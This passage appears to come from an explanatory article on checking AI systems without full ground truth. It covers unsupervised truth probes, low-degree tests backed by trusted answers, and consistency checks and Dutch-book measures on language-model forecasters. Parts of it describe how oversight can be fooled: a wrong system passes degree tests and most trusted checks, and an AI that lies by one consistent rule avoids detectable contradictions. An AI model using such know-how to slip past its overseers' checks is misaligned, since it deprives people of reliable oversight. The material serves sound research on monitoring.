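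The second term prevents the classifier from answering 50% to everything. The argument was that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the relation.

The exact reversal of the truth also meets the requirement that the values for a claim and its negation add up to 1, since it gives 0 to every true claim and 1 to its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no labelling of the questions does equally well, as long as each negation gets the opposite label. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such labellings, or about 10³⁰¹.

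This happened in their experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film reviews and trained classifiers to tell whether each review was positive. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the classifiers detected the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the classifiers learned Alice's opinion.

Adding more relations helps only up to a point. If x is true and y is false, the reversal calls x false, y true and "x and y" true, so a check on AND would expose it. But we can label 20 independent claims true or false in 1,048,576 ways, and if we then work out every compound claim by logic, each set of answers passes every logical check, though only one set is true. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices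 will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other.

### How many trusted answers are needed

An overseer needs some answers from a trusted source to choose between consistent alternatives, and needs fewer of them when the relation is stronger. If a score for the clinic's forms has degree 2, then 211 trusted scores are enough if we choose the forms well, for example by taking those with at most two ticks. The scores of all 524,288 forms on which the first box is blank would not be enough, because they don't depend on the 20 coefficients that involve that box.

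Learning a yes/no function takes even fewer trusted decisions. Nisan and Szegedy's theorem implies that a yes/no function of degree 2 depends on at most four boxes, so there are at most about 318 million such functions of 20 boxes. Any two of them disagree on at least a quarter of all forms. With trusted decisions on 85 random forms, the probability that some wrong function of this kind matches them all is below 1%.

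This suggests that an overseer could check an AI system's decisions in two steps. The system decides on every form, and the overseer first tests whether the decisions have degree at most 2, using only real forms. To do so, the overseer picks three boxes, fixes the others and looks at the eight resulting forms. If the degree is at most 2, the four forms with an even number of ticks among the three boxes get as many yes decisions as the other four. This test needs no trusted answers, so the overseer can repeat it many times. The overseer then compares the system's decisions with 85 trusted ones. Even if the system had the list of those 85 forms in advance, it probably could not find a wrong degree-2 rule that matched all the trusted decisions.

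The arrangement depends on the correct decisions also having degree 2, and testing the AI system's decisions can't show that they do. Suppose the drug is dangerous only for patients who have all of ten particular conditions. An AI system that recommends the drug for everyone passes every test of degree. Only one form in 1,024 has all ten boxes ticked, so the system also matches all 85 trusted decisions about 92% of the time.

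### What consistency checks have caught

Consistency checks on language models use relations that are weaker than low degree but that people can understand. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed these checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't judge whether an answer is correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and a bail-decision model that released a defendant only after they added a felony to the defendant's record. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again.

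In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. They counted a violation only if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 60%. By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule for negations on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles.

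The researchers then compared violations with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower is better. Across forecasters, the correlation depended strongly on the rule:

| Rule | Prediction markets | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
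| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined rules were only slightly more informative than this general test of ability, although a second way of measuring violations correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both forecasting and following the rules.

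A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every question, it satisfies the rule for negations, the rule for paraphrases and one of the rules for conditional probabilities.

Andrews and Sarkar looked for every inconsistency in a set of forecasts at once. They treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two separate ranges of a share's return, and 0.8167 to the two combined. A gambler who bought bets on the separate ranges and sold one on the combined range would earn about 1.1% of the total stake, whatever happened.

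Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but accuracy varied much less than consistency, with all Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Adding a news headline to the question made the main model, GPT-OSS-120B, less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase its inconsistency tenfold.

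### Whether training for consistency produces truth

Even if accurate models are more consistent, making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together better. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

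Making forecasts consistent can make some of them less accurate, as an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second chance can't be higher than the first, and the smallest adjustment that fixes this changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment makes it five points too high.

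Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to revise forecasts by GPT-5.1. It saw the forecasts for a group of related questions along with GPT-5.1's reasoning about each one. Its training rewarded accuracy on past questions with known outcomes, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 new questions and compared it with other methods:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
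|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained without seeing the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

A violation here means that the probabilities of all possible outcomes do not add up to 1. The two methods that achieved perfect consistency were among the least accurate. Removing the reward for consistency did not significantly change accuracy, while removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement. The known outcomes served as trusted answers, and without them the training method would have had nothing to tie its forecasts to events.

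Training a model for accuracy does seem to make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model only on whether its forecasts came true, and its forecasts also became more consistent.

A language model may learn a consistent falsehood as easily as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with small models whose training text mixed correct answers with errors. When all the errors followed the same false rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. With two false rules, this rose to 79%, but only because the errors' share of the probability was split between the two rules. The correct answer's share, compared with all the false answers together, was about 48% in both cases.

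*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports more encouraging results, which it describes as preliminary. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters judged solutions written by GPT-5, some of them deceptive. When asked directly, it failed to identify the deceptive ones. But the researchers also measured how much more probability the model assigned to several solutions together than separately, and the deceptive solutions scored lower on this measure. These results are compatible with those about false rules, because lies invented separately may well contradict each other, while an AI system that always lies according to the same rule would avoid such contradictions.

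### Judgments that a model could learn

Chen and colleagues see their protocol for low-degree oracles as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple class of machine-learning models can learn. They leave open whether a single prover could convince a verifier of claims about such learnable oracles.

Answers that are easy to learn can still be hard to verify. Suppose we know that a panel prescribes the drug on every form, except possibly one. We can predict its decisions with at least 99.9999% accuracy by always guessing yes. But to check that there is no exception, a verifier would have to ask about a large share of the forms, even with a prover's help, as with parity.

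Suppose that the panel prescribes whenever the number of ticks in some unknown group of boxes is odd. Trusted decisions on the twenty forms with a single tick reveal the whole rule. Any two such rules disagree on half of all forms, so each random form has an even chance of exposing a false claim about the rule. A protocol for learnable judgments would need any two possible judges to disagree similarly often, but two competent lawyers may disagree about only one clause in a thousand, in which case random checks would rarely distinguish them.
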